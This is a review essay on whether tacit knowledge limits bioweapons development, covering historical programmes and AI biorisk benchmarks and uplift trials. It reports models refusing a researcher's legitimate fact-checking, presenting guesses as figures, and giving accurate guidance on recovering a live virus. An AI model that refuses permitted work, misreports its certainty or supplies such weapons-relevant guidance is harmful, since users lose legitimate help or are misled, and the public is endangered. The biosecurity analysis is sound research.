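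Scientific papers leave out most of the practical knowledge behind an experiment. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, gives the example of a controversial bird flu experiment. The team spent ten years preparing it and four more doing the research, then published the result in eight pages. The roundtable also describes how organisations can lose knowledge. After the Cold War, specialists retired from the American nuclear weapons complex, and when the government tried in the early 2000s to make a foam for Trident warheads again, it ran into technical problems and rising costs.

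Evaluators of AI models can test only some of this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on multiple-choice questions, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, that were meant to baffle anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. Every model tested beat 63 per cent, the score at the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. This is good evidence that models have absorbed some of the judgement that scientists normally get from experience. However, multiple-choice questions cannot measure manual skill or how well a team works together.

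### Four attempts and their results

The best-known cases range from a superpower to one man.

| Case | People | Money | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Tens of thousands at its height | Very large state funding | 1920s to early 1990s | Working weapons, though fewer kinds than it wanted |
| Iraq | A much smaller state programme | State funding | 1970s to 1991, with interruptions | Filled bombs and warheads, never used |
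| Aum Shinrikyo | A few trained scientists in a sect of thousands | Ample, from followers and businesses | About 1990 to 1995 | No known deaths from its biological attacks |
| 2001 anthrax letters | One career specialist, according to the FBI | A salary and an employer's laboratory | A few weeks, after two decades of experience | Five deaths |

Aum is the most useful case for judging whether intelligence is enough to build a biological weapon. Seiichi Endo, its leading biologist, had studied viruses and genetic engineering at graduate school in Kyoto. *Barriers to Bioweapons* uses the term "sub-expert" for people like him, who know the theory and have a scientific specialism but have never done practical weapons work. According to *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017), the sect's anthrax attacks in 1993 failed so completely that the police discovered them only while investigating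 its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame on how Aum was run. Its leaders valued loyalty above scientific competence, members worked in fear, and everybody had to avoid detection. When Aum moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, it lost tacit knowledge. Shoko Asahara, the sect's leader, wondered whether American talk of biological weapons being easy to make was disinformation meant to waste terrorists' time.

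But Aum made sarin under the same leader and in the same secrecy, and the nerve agent killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000 in the subway attack. Bad management therefore can't be the whole explanation. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the main study of the sect, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). He suggested another explanation at the launch of its first edition. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". If he is right, Aum's biologists lacked manual skill and practical judgement, which Endo's education had not provided.

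Past programmes were also short of time. Fox News' report *Study* quotes Danzig and his colleagues' conclusion that terrorists need time for trial and error, and describes persistence as the key to Aum's success with sarin. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, finds that Aum continued its biological work despite repeated failure. A group that keeps trying may eventually acquire the skill it lacks, so five years of failure do not prove that it would still have failed after ten.

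The person who posted anthrax to journalists and politicians in 2001 had far fewer resources than Aum and killed five people. The FBI concluded that this was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for more than 20 years at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, greater intelligence would have added little, because the attacker already had the skill, the equipment and permission to use it, all of which an outsider would have had to acquire.

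### How states wasted their experts

Written instructions were not enough to transfer a Soviet anthrax weapon from one site to another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that a Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the procedure to the site took three additional years of experiment and testing. The final weapon differed from the original. The plant's staff were professionals with the full backing of a superpower, and they had access to the designers, which a terrorist working from a paper would not have.

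The wider Soviet programme had worse problems. The KGB, the Communist Party and the state's trade unions placed representatives in every facility and interfered in scientific questions. Some staff falsified results. Earlier, Stalin's support for the biologist Trofim Lysenko had driven out many competent scientists. After the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the work also had to stay hidden. Managers kept projects and teams apart, so discoveries at one institute did not spread to others. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the programme had achieved no more than its American rival by the 1960s despite a 20-year head start, and in its last two decades it produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered agent, even with enormous resources.

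Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base, as the political scientist Jacques Hymans notes in the 2016 roundtable, but the regime soon replaced professional scientists with loyal members of the Ba'ath Party. Political violence, secrecy and interruptions damaged the programme further. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still considers the programme a failure, because her standard for success is a weapon that could cause mass casualties when delivered.

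Programmes outside dictatorships also wasted expertise. The American programme lasted almost three decades and had good scientists, but it lacked unified management, was repeatedly reorganised and rarely had a high priority. It produced and tested weapons that the armed forces did not much want. Nobody kept politicians informed and the money flowing, as General Leslie Groves had done for the atomic bomb, so projects stopped and started. South Africa's scientists had complete freedom from political and military control, but their programme did no better. Hymans points out that it did supply assassination weapons, its main task, so whether it failed depends on what one thinks it was for.

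### The argument of *Barriers to Bioweapons*

The article *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argued that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, explains why. A biological weapon depends on living organisms, or on substances they make, and organisms change and react to how people handle them. Workers therefore have to adapt any procedure to their own site, and they learn how to do so mostly from each other. She describes tacit knowledge as "local, person specific, private, and noncumulative".

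A programme's success then depends on whether its managers let people learn. She lists three influences from inside a programme: how the work is organised, how managers behave, and the social setting in which staff create knowledge. Another five come from outside, including foreign help, economic conditions and the priority that leaders give the work. Secrecy worsens almost all of them. It encourages leaders to recruit for loyalty, split teams up and avoid outside advice. She values the Convention even without inspectors because it forces weapon makers to work in secret, which makes their work worse.

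The Soviet Union already had more scientific talent than it could use well. Party officials overruled scientists, and institutes did not know what others had discovered. Adding 15 IQ points to every employee would not have fixed either problem, which seriously weakens the claim that smarter people would be more dangerous.

Kathleen Vogel has made a related argument about people who already have the skill. Her *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) looks at former weapons scientists from a Kazakh facility and calls for ways to measure how their tacit knowledge might erode over time. Unlike a stolen document, which can be as useful after 20 years as on the first day, a scientist may become less useful without practice. In the more recent *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel notes that tacit skill mattered in past state and non-state programmes, and judges that AI's use in weapons development "remains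 distant".

In a 2014 paper on tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime, Revill and Jefferson take a position between the two camps. They agree that discussions of biological weapons often neglect tacit knowledge, but find that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of it. They wrote this years before the first capable chatbots. If they are right, chatbots should erode the barrier further because they can answer follow-up questions.

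Hymans admires the book but complains that it never says clearly what counts as success. He thinks this matters because mass killing may be easier than making a battlefield weapon, which needs predictable effects and must not endanger the army using it. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands had the wind blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. That distinction is fair for an army, but a terrorist might accept much less control. Her evidence is stronger on why states failed to get the arsenals they wanted than on whether a cruder attack would need the same skills.

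The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that the Soviet programme was so badly run that its failure with genetic engineering is weak evidence about whether a well-run programme would succeed. Hymans asks how such a programme achieved anything at all. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a few facility directors and politicians shielded their scientists from the system. If so, good management can overcome these barriers in parts of a badly run organisation.

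### The case that skill is an overstated barrier

Brent and McKelvey want people to stop assuming weapon makers need tacit knowledge. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011 and then 69 more on the island of Utøya. Breivik had no formal scientific training and worked alone. He learned from the internet how to carry out difficult chemical syntheses, chose between methods, solved unexpected problems and kept notes for others to follow. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey think this work was easily more complex than the procedures biologists use with animal viruses.

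Brent and McKelvey then break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities that an adviser could describe in words. They tested whether AI models could describe them by talking with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus in the laboratory. They conclude that AI companies have underestimated the danger by treating the need for tacit knowledge as a safeguard, and they call for better benchmarks and stronger limits on access. Those models are now far behind the best, so if Brent and McKelvey are right about 2024, the guidance available today should be better.

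Harvard's Belfer Center thinks language models can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, says more cautiously that AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and that models can now help with problems in real time through video and audio.

Breivik's case shows that a determined person can sometimes replace an apprenticeship with reading and repeated attempts. But it is a single case, and Brent and McKelvey chose it because he succeeded. He also worked in chemistry, where Danzig thinks written instructions are more useful than in biology. The complexity of a procedure is also a poor measure of the tacit knowledge it requires, because a procedure with 100 steps may be entirely explicit, while a single step may depend on a manual skill that takes months to learn.

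Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes several replies to the general argument that AI removes the barrier:

- Novices cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong.
- Even perfect instructions are still explicit knowledge, and do not give the reader laboratory skill.
- People who treat tacit knowledge as a set of tips ignore what teams and organisations know.
- Most assessments look only at how someone might design an agent, although later stages require different skills and all the stages have to fit together.

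The first of these will weaken as models make fewer mistakes. The second does not depend on how good the model is, and it has some experimental support, since the novices Hong and colleagues studied did not complete laboratory tasks significantly more often with AI. Team knowledge is harder to judge. The anthrax letters suggest that an expert can work without a team, but Ivins, if he was the attacker, had spent his career in a large institute and learned from colleagues there. Some later stages may also matter less for a contagious agent, which spreads partly by itself, than they did for the weapons states tried to mass-produce.

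Much of the dispute arises because the two sides mean different kinds of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey are persuasive about diagnostic judgement, because an adviser can ask what happened and suggest what to check, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is persuasive about manual skill and large programmes. Neither side has shown how much manual skill a patient novice with a good adviser could learn in a year or two, which is probably the most important thing to know about lone actors.

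### Which barriers intelligence would lower

A more intelligent person would learn the written part of a subject faster, need fewer examples to recognise why something had failed, and be better at noticing gaps in their own knowledge. An AI adviser can offer similar help, though the user still has to observe and describe what happened. Greater intelligence or AI advice should therefore help most with learning written knowledge and diagnosing failures.

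Manual skill takes practice at any level of intelligence. Suppose each attempt at a delicate procedure takes two weeks and an ordinary learner needs 30 attempts, or 60 weeks. Someone who learns twice as much from each failure needs 15 attempts and saves 30 weeks. But greater intelligence can't shorten the two weeks each attempt takes, and it helps less when the learner fails through clumsiness than through misunderstanding.

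In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that about 20 per cent of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could synthesise a virus in a laboratory, compared with about 1 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. These figures are informed guesses, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, most of the gap comes from specialised knowledge and practice, because the two groups do not differ enough in intelligence to explain a twentyfold difference.

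However intelligent they are, attackers still need money, premises, materials and enough time without interruption. A group also needs members who trust each other and will not go to the police. A brilliant leader might manage people better, but low intelligence was not why Asahara and Saddam Hussein ran their organisations badly. They wanted obedience, which made it harder to do good science.

AI assistance could affect secrecy in a way that personal intelligence could not. A lone actor who needs advice normally has to ask someone who might become suspicious. Asking a model avoids that, although a company that monitors its service may notice the questions. AI assistance would make up for a lack of expertise more than a lack of helpers, since the actor would still do all the physical work alone.

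### How far a few cases can be trusted

Aum's failure shows that education and money do not guarantee a biological weapon, but one case is far too little evidence that practised skill will always be necessary. Bleek counts only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's and the 2001 letters. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the sect a key data point because there are so few others. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on unconventional terrorism, found that some writers cited Aum to dismiss the threat and others cited it to argue that the threat is real.

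Three failed programmes are too few to rule out a high chance of success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the covert programmes of Iraq, South Africa and Aum as failures. If each had an independent 40 per cent chance of succeeding, all three would still fail about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Each programme's chance of success would have to be above 63 per cent for three failures to be less than 5 per cent likely.

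There are also too few cases to show which barrier mattered most. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares five programmes using eight influences, several of which went wrong together. Iraq had secrecy, political violence and too little expertise at the same time, so nobody can say how it would have done with only one of these problems. Montgomery suggested a table comparing every programme on every influence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the influences interact in ways too complex for a table, which is reasonable but makes her theory hard to test.

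The known cases may be unrepresentative too. The police learned of Aum's anthrax attacks only because of its later crimes, so other failed attempts may have gone undetected. A competent state programme might also have stayed secret, which would make the historical record falsely reassuring. Much of what we know about Aum comes from interviews with convicted members, some of them on death row, who may have misremembered events or had reasons to play down their part.

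All of these attempts also took place before modern gene editing and AI advisers. The sociologist Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 roundtable, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims would hold for the gene-editing method CRISPR, which appeared when the book was nearly finished. In her later article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make expertise unnecessary, but that expertise has remained the main obstacle. That record is a good reason to distrust the next such prediction, but earlier technologies, unlike AI advisers, did not answer questions or suggest why an experiment had failed.

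## Tests of what AI adds to knowledge and planning

Researchers can measure, without laboratory work, how well AI models answer questions and explain failed experiments. Benchmarks measure what a model knows on its own, while uplift trials measure how much of that knowledge a person manages to use. Both produce written answers or computer code, so they are good evidence about explicit knowledge but weak evidence about manual skill, materials and secrecy.

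### Benchmarks and their newest results

Benchmarks are popular because they are cheap to repeat and their results are easy to compare across companies and over time. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of the biological tests in Anthropic's latest reports, 50 per cent in OpenAI's and 80 per cent in Google DeepMind's.

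Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than other common tests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety and published it in 2025. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in difficult virology experiments, and many include images. The test's developers tried to choose problems that people learn to solve through practice and cannot look up online, but they left out explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of the time outscored 94 per cent of the experts.

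The experts' average looks poor partly because of the scoring. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a person or model gets the mark only by selecting every true statement and no false ones. On a question with five statements, someone with a 74 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, would get the question right only 22 per cent of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). A score of 61 per cent would require about 91 per cent accuracy on each statement. A model can therefore score almost three times as high as the experts without knowing nearly three times as much.

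The newest scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

| Model | Source | Questions | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Full test | About 61% | 21.6% |
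| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Full test | 58% | 22.1% |
| Beam | *Beam Model Technical Report* | Text-only questions | 52% | 21.1% |

All three models scored far above the experts, but the test no longer separates the best models well. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It also improved a little on a related test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored between two older Anthropic models, Opus 5 at 55 per cent and Mythos 5 at 59 per cent. With an earlier version of Anthropic's testing software, Opus 5 had scored 59 per cent and Mythos 5 had scored 56, so a gap of three or four points can evidently come from the software. On the human pathogens test, all 13 models in the Beam comparison beat the experts' 31 per cent, and the top five were within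 one point of each other.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many benchmark tasks have become uninformative, but that recent models have gained most on difficult tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average over easy and hard questions can hide these gains.

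Developers have responded with new types of test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not simply recall the answers. Other new tests cover inventing computational methods and running a simulated laboratory. These tests are closer to research than multiple-choice questions are, but OpenAI calls its own two exploratory, and 21 results is a small sample for judging how well a model predicts experiments.

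### The trials of 2024

The first test of chatbots on attack planning had no comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes how three small groups of students without scientific training used several models in 2023 to see how far they could get. The organisers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they did not check how much the students could have found with a search engine.

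RAND added that comparison in 2024 by randomly assigning teams to plan a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The 45 participants had varying experience of biology and language models. Plans written with a model did not score significantly higher. RAND tested two models, and scores were slightly higher with one and slightly lower with the other, as often happens by chance. The models were public versions that refused some of the participants' questions. Because each team wrote its plan together, RAND had fewer than 45 plans to compare.

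OpenAI's study, also from 2024, had 100 participants, 50 with doctorates in biology and 50 students. Some used the internet alone and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, which by the usual convention means chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than 5 per cent of the time.

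A gain that is not statistically significant may still be real. If individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, and 25 experts worked with GPT-4 and 25 without it, the 95% interval around a gain of 0.88 would run from about −0.3 to 2.0, so GPT-4 could have lowered scores slightly or raised them by two points out of ten. The 2024 studies are reasonable evidence that the models of the time did not transform people's ability to plan an attack, but they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

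Peppin and colleagues also noticed that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in both studies and in a test of Claude 3, for which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants. The three results are therefore less independent than they look. If the consultancy's tasks or scoring rules were poor at detecting what AI adds, all three results could be wrong in the same direction.

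### Novices with several models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, ran a longer trial with better models. All their participants were biology novices. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI, which controlled for differences in individual ability. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task each, and each person worked either only with AI or only without it.

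Participants with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers. Those without it could use the internet but had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. These conditions are much closer to how a determined person would use AI than a benchmark that gives a model one attempt at each question.

The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it, which is roughly 3.4 times as high and a gain of about 12 percentage points, but the novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong. Even the lower end of the interval is far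 above 1, the value that would mean no difference, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. On the human pathogens test, AI raised novices' score from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent, and experts scored 31 per cent. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The comparison shows that novices with AI can match unaided specialists on written tests, but not that specialists would lose their advantage if both groups had AI.

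AI did not help novices on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise. Novices without AI scored 58.2 per cent and those with it scored 53.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, some of AI's benefit to novices comes from helping them find the right source. The result deserves little weight, though, because the organisers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

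The trial has other limits. The written part rests on ten people, several participants had tested language models before, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Some participants found questions from two of the public benchmarks online. None of these problems could plausibly explain an effect this large, but they make the exact figure of 4.16 an unreliable forecast for other people and tasks.

### When the model does better without the user

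On most tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who were using AI. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent and the novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench, a broad test of biological research skills, the best model scored 60.5 per cent and the novices 42.2 per cent. The novices had several strong models, ample time and internet access, but they would usually have scored higher by copying the best model's answers.

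They lost the difference in how they used the models. A novice may word a question badly, pick the wrong reply when two models disagree, or reject a correct answer that looks odd. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.1 per cent of the participants with AI tried to verify what it told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On these tasks, then, users' judgement about when to trust the models limited how well they did.

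However, novices with AI outscored the best model alone, by 27.8 per cent to 21.1, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. On the human pathogens test, they matched the average model. So people sometimes added something, perhaps by asking follow-up questions or noticing a contradiction.

This result means that a model's score when tested alone overstates how much it helps an ordinary user. But this gap could shrink even if the models' knowledge doesn't improve, because users may learn to ask better questions and software can do more of the asking for them. More intelligent novices might also make better use of the model, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. If they do, cognitive enhancement and AI assistance would reinforce each other.

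Simply obeying the model would not be safe on a long project. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave overoptimistic plans and some figures that turned out to be guesses, though it readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it were more likely to catch the errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. This fits with the novice trial, where deferring to the model helped. Unlike a wrong answer on a benchmark, which loses one mark, a wrong step in a project can ruin all the later ones. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time at each of 20 necessary steps, and nobody catches its mistakes, it gets the whole sequence right only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it does so 82 per cent of the time. The need for an expert to check the work would therefore fall quickly as models became more reliable.

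The novices were also badly overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those without it. AI made them more confident as well as more accurate. Someone planning an attack in secret, with nobody to consult, would have trouble telling which parts of the plan were sound.

AI may have helped most with correcting mistakes. It increased the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, although the 95% interval is wide, from 6 to 67. Yet only 12% of participants called error detection the most useful kind of help, while more chose explanations or information. If the measurement is right, it supports Brent and McKelvey on diagnostic judgement but not on manual skill, which the 153-person laboratory trial was better designed to test.

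### Refusals, secrecy and self-assessment

A model may refuse to answer a biology question, and evaluators have to decide how to count refusals. If a model refuses 20 questions out of 100 and answers 48 of the other 80 correctly, it scores 60 per cent if the evaluator leaves out the refusals and 48 per cent if they count as wrong. SecureBio leaves them out, so its 61 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the questions the model answered and doesn't measure how much help the public can get from it. For several scores, Anthropic instead used an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards removed. Both methods are sensible ways to find out what a model knows, which matters if someone steals it or gets round its safeguards, but they don't estimate uplift for an ordinary customer.

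Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They infer that the safeguards did hardly anything to prevent misuse, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The participants were answering benchmark questions, many of which a student or vaccine researcher might reasonably ask, and a model that answers those may still refuse an openly malicious request. The finding does show that novices in 2025 could get a great deal of dual-use knowledge from the models despite their safeguards.

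Secrecy makes many other results hard to interpret. Developers have good reason to withhold test questions and detailed answers, which could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg found that they also left out facts that would not obviously help one. For a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a danger threshold of five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, so the threshold appears to be 125 per cent, which would make sense if scores could exceed 100. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers can't tell whether a result just below the threshold is reassuring.

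Developers that test their own models also have a reason to test less thoroughly. Ho and Berg note that finding a dangerous ability brings extra safeguards and delay. When they reviewed eight leading developers in June 2025, they found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Skipping such tests would be worse than testing imperfectly, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest protection.

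Outside evaluators provide a check on developers' self-assessment, though they depend on the developer for access. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered its preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Eighteen days is a short time to examine a complicated system, however. SecureBio also wrote several of the benchmarks that it and the developers use, so a flaw in those tests could affect everyone's results.

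### From a score to a probability of attack

The most serious criticism of desk-based tests is that nobody knows how to convert their results into a probability of harm. Peppin, who worked at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and colleagues argue that getting information is only an early stage in a long process that also requires materials, specialised skills and laboratories. In 2024, they knew of no study that had measured how better information affects the later stages. They concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology, and called for research on the whole process.

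Part of that conclusion is out of date. The studies behind it found no significant uplift on written tasks, but Zhang and colleagues have since found a great deal. The objection about later stages has held up better. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence research, says his review of the field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), is mostly about what the tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also finds significant limitations in translating benchmark performance into real-world risk, and recommends a method that ties benchmark results to particular quantities in a model of the risk.

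A simple version of such a model shows why the conversion is difficult. Suppose an attack requires a sound plan and successful laboratory work, and 2 per cent of people with a sound plan succeed in the laboratory. If AI raises the share of people with a sound plan from 5 to 17 per cent, the share who succeed at both rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3.4 in 1,000. Both shares rise by a factor of 3.4, but the absolute gain shrinks from 12 percentage points to about a quarter of a point. The factor stays the same only if the people whom AI helps to plan are as good in the laboratory as those who could plan without it. They are probably worse, since people who can plan unaided are more likely to have had training. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the rise from 5 to 17 per cent comes from benchmark questions, not from plans for an attack.

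Ho and Berg point out that a model that does badly on these benchmarks is unlikely to help an attacker much, whereas one that does well may or may not. The benchmarks were therefore most useful when models were failing them. Models now beat experts on the hardest common test, and scores that high cannot show whether a model would be much help to an attacker.

Some tests may not measure the ability they are named for. Anthropic intends to retire an automated test of DNA design because it doubts that a good result is meaningful evidence that the design would work. The grading could fail some valid answers and pass some useless ones. Even when a result is meaningful, its implications may be unclear. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not cross the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but asks what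 higher number would have crossed it.

The usual reply to these objections is that waiting for proof could be very harmful. The only conclusive evidence that AI enables biological attacks might be an attack, and by the time researchers complete a careful laboratory trial, the models they tested are out of date. Ho and Berg accept most of the sceptics' objections and deny that the tests are strong evidence that amateurs could build weapons with AI. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the company could not rule out the danger. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Claude Mythos 5.1. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon, so it applies the safeguards as if the model could.

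Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that before a model's wide release, governments and developers should either show that it does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or protect it much better. Taken literally, the demand for proof would be very hard to meet, because no desk-based test can show that a capable model is harmless. Precaution can also hinder legitimate work. When Turner asked AI models to check the facts in his review, nearly all of them refused at some point because of the subject, and he had to do it by hand. The case for acting without proof is strongest for measures that a developer can later relax, such as refusing a narrow class of requests, because a mistake there wastes some researchers' time. It is weaker for permanent or sweeping restrictions, which would need better evidence than a benchmark can give.

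## Trials with novices in a laboratory

Written tests cannot show whether someone with an AI adviser can do the physical work. The best evidence comes from a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices taught themselves laboratory skills, half using only the internet and half also using the leading AI models of the time. AI made no detectable difference to how many people finished the main sequence of tasks, though it probably helped participants get further. The trial also provides rare, though limited, evidence on whether people who reason better do better at this kind of work.

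Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, report that most of the participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They were paid by the hour and could attend 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all.

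The five tasks were harmless but required general skills that building a virus would also require, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and no training except in safety and in the use of AI. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask another person for help, because the organisers blocked email and messaging.

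Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI. The 77 people with AI could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so this blocking cannot explain the results. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues also registered their main comparison in advance, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards.

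### Nine completions

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A novice can therefore sometimes learn all three skills from the internet in eight weeks if somebody else provides the laboratory. Some summaries of the trial wrongly say that nobody completed all three tasks.

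Nine completions are too few for a good comparison. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8 per cent compared with 6.6. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, that interval is consistent with a rate with AI anywhere from less than 2 per cent to about 17.

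Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and 153 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Far fewer people finished, and at the success rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed, but it cannot rule out a smaller gain that would still matter.

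More people succeeded at the individual tasks, which makes those comparisons more informative. Active Site reports that the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without it. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

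That is the best sign of uplift in the trial, but not a strong one. Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four tasks after the warm-up exercise, and four independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 19 per cent of the time even if AI were useless. Leaving out people who missed sessions also weakens the benefit of random assignment, since those who kept coming with AI may differ from those who kept coming without it.
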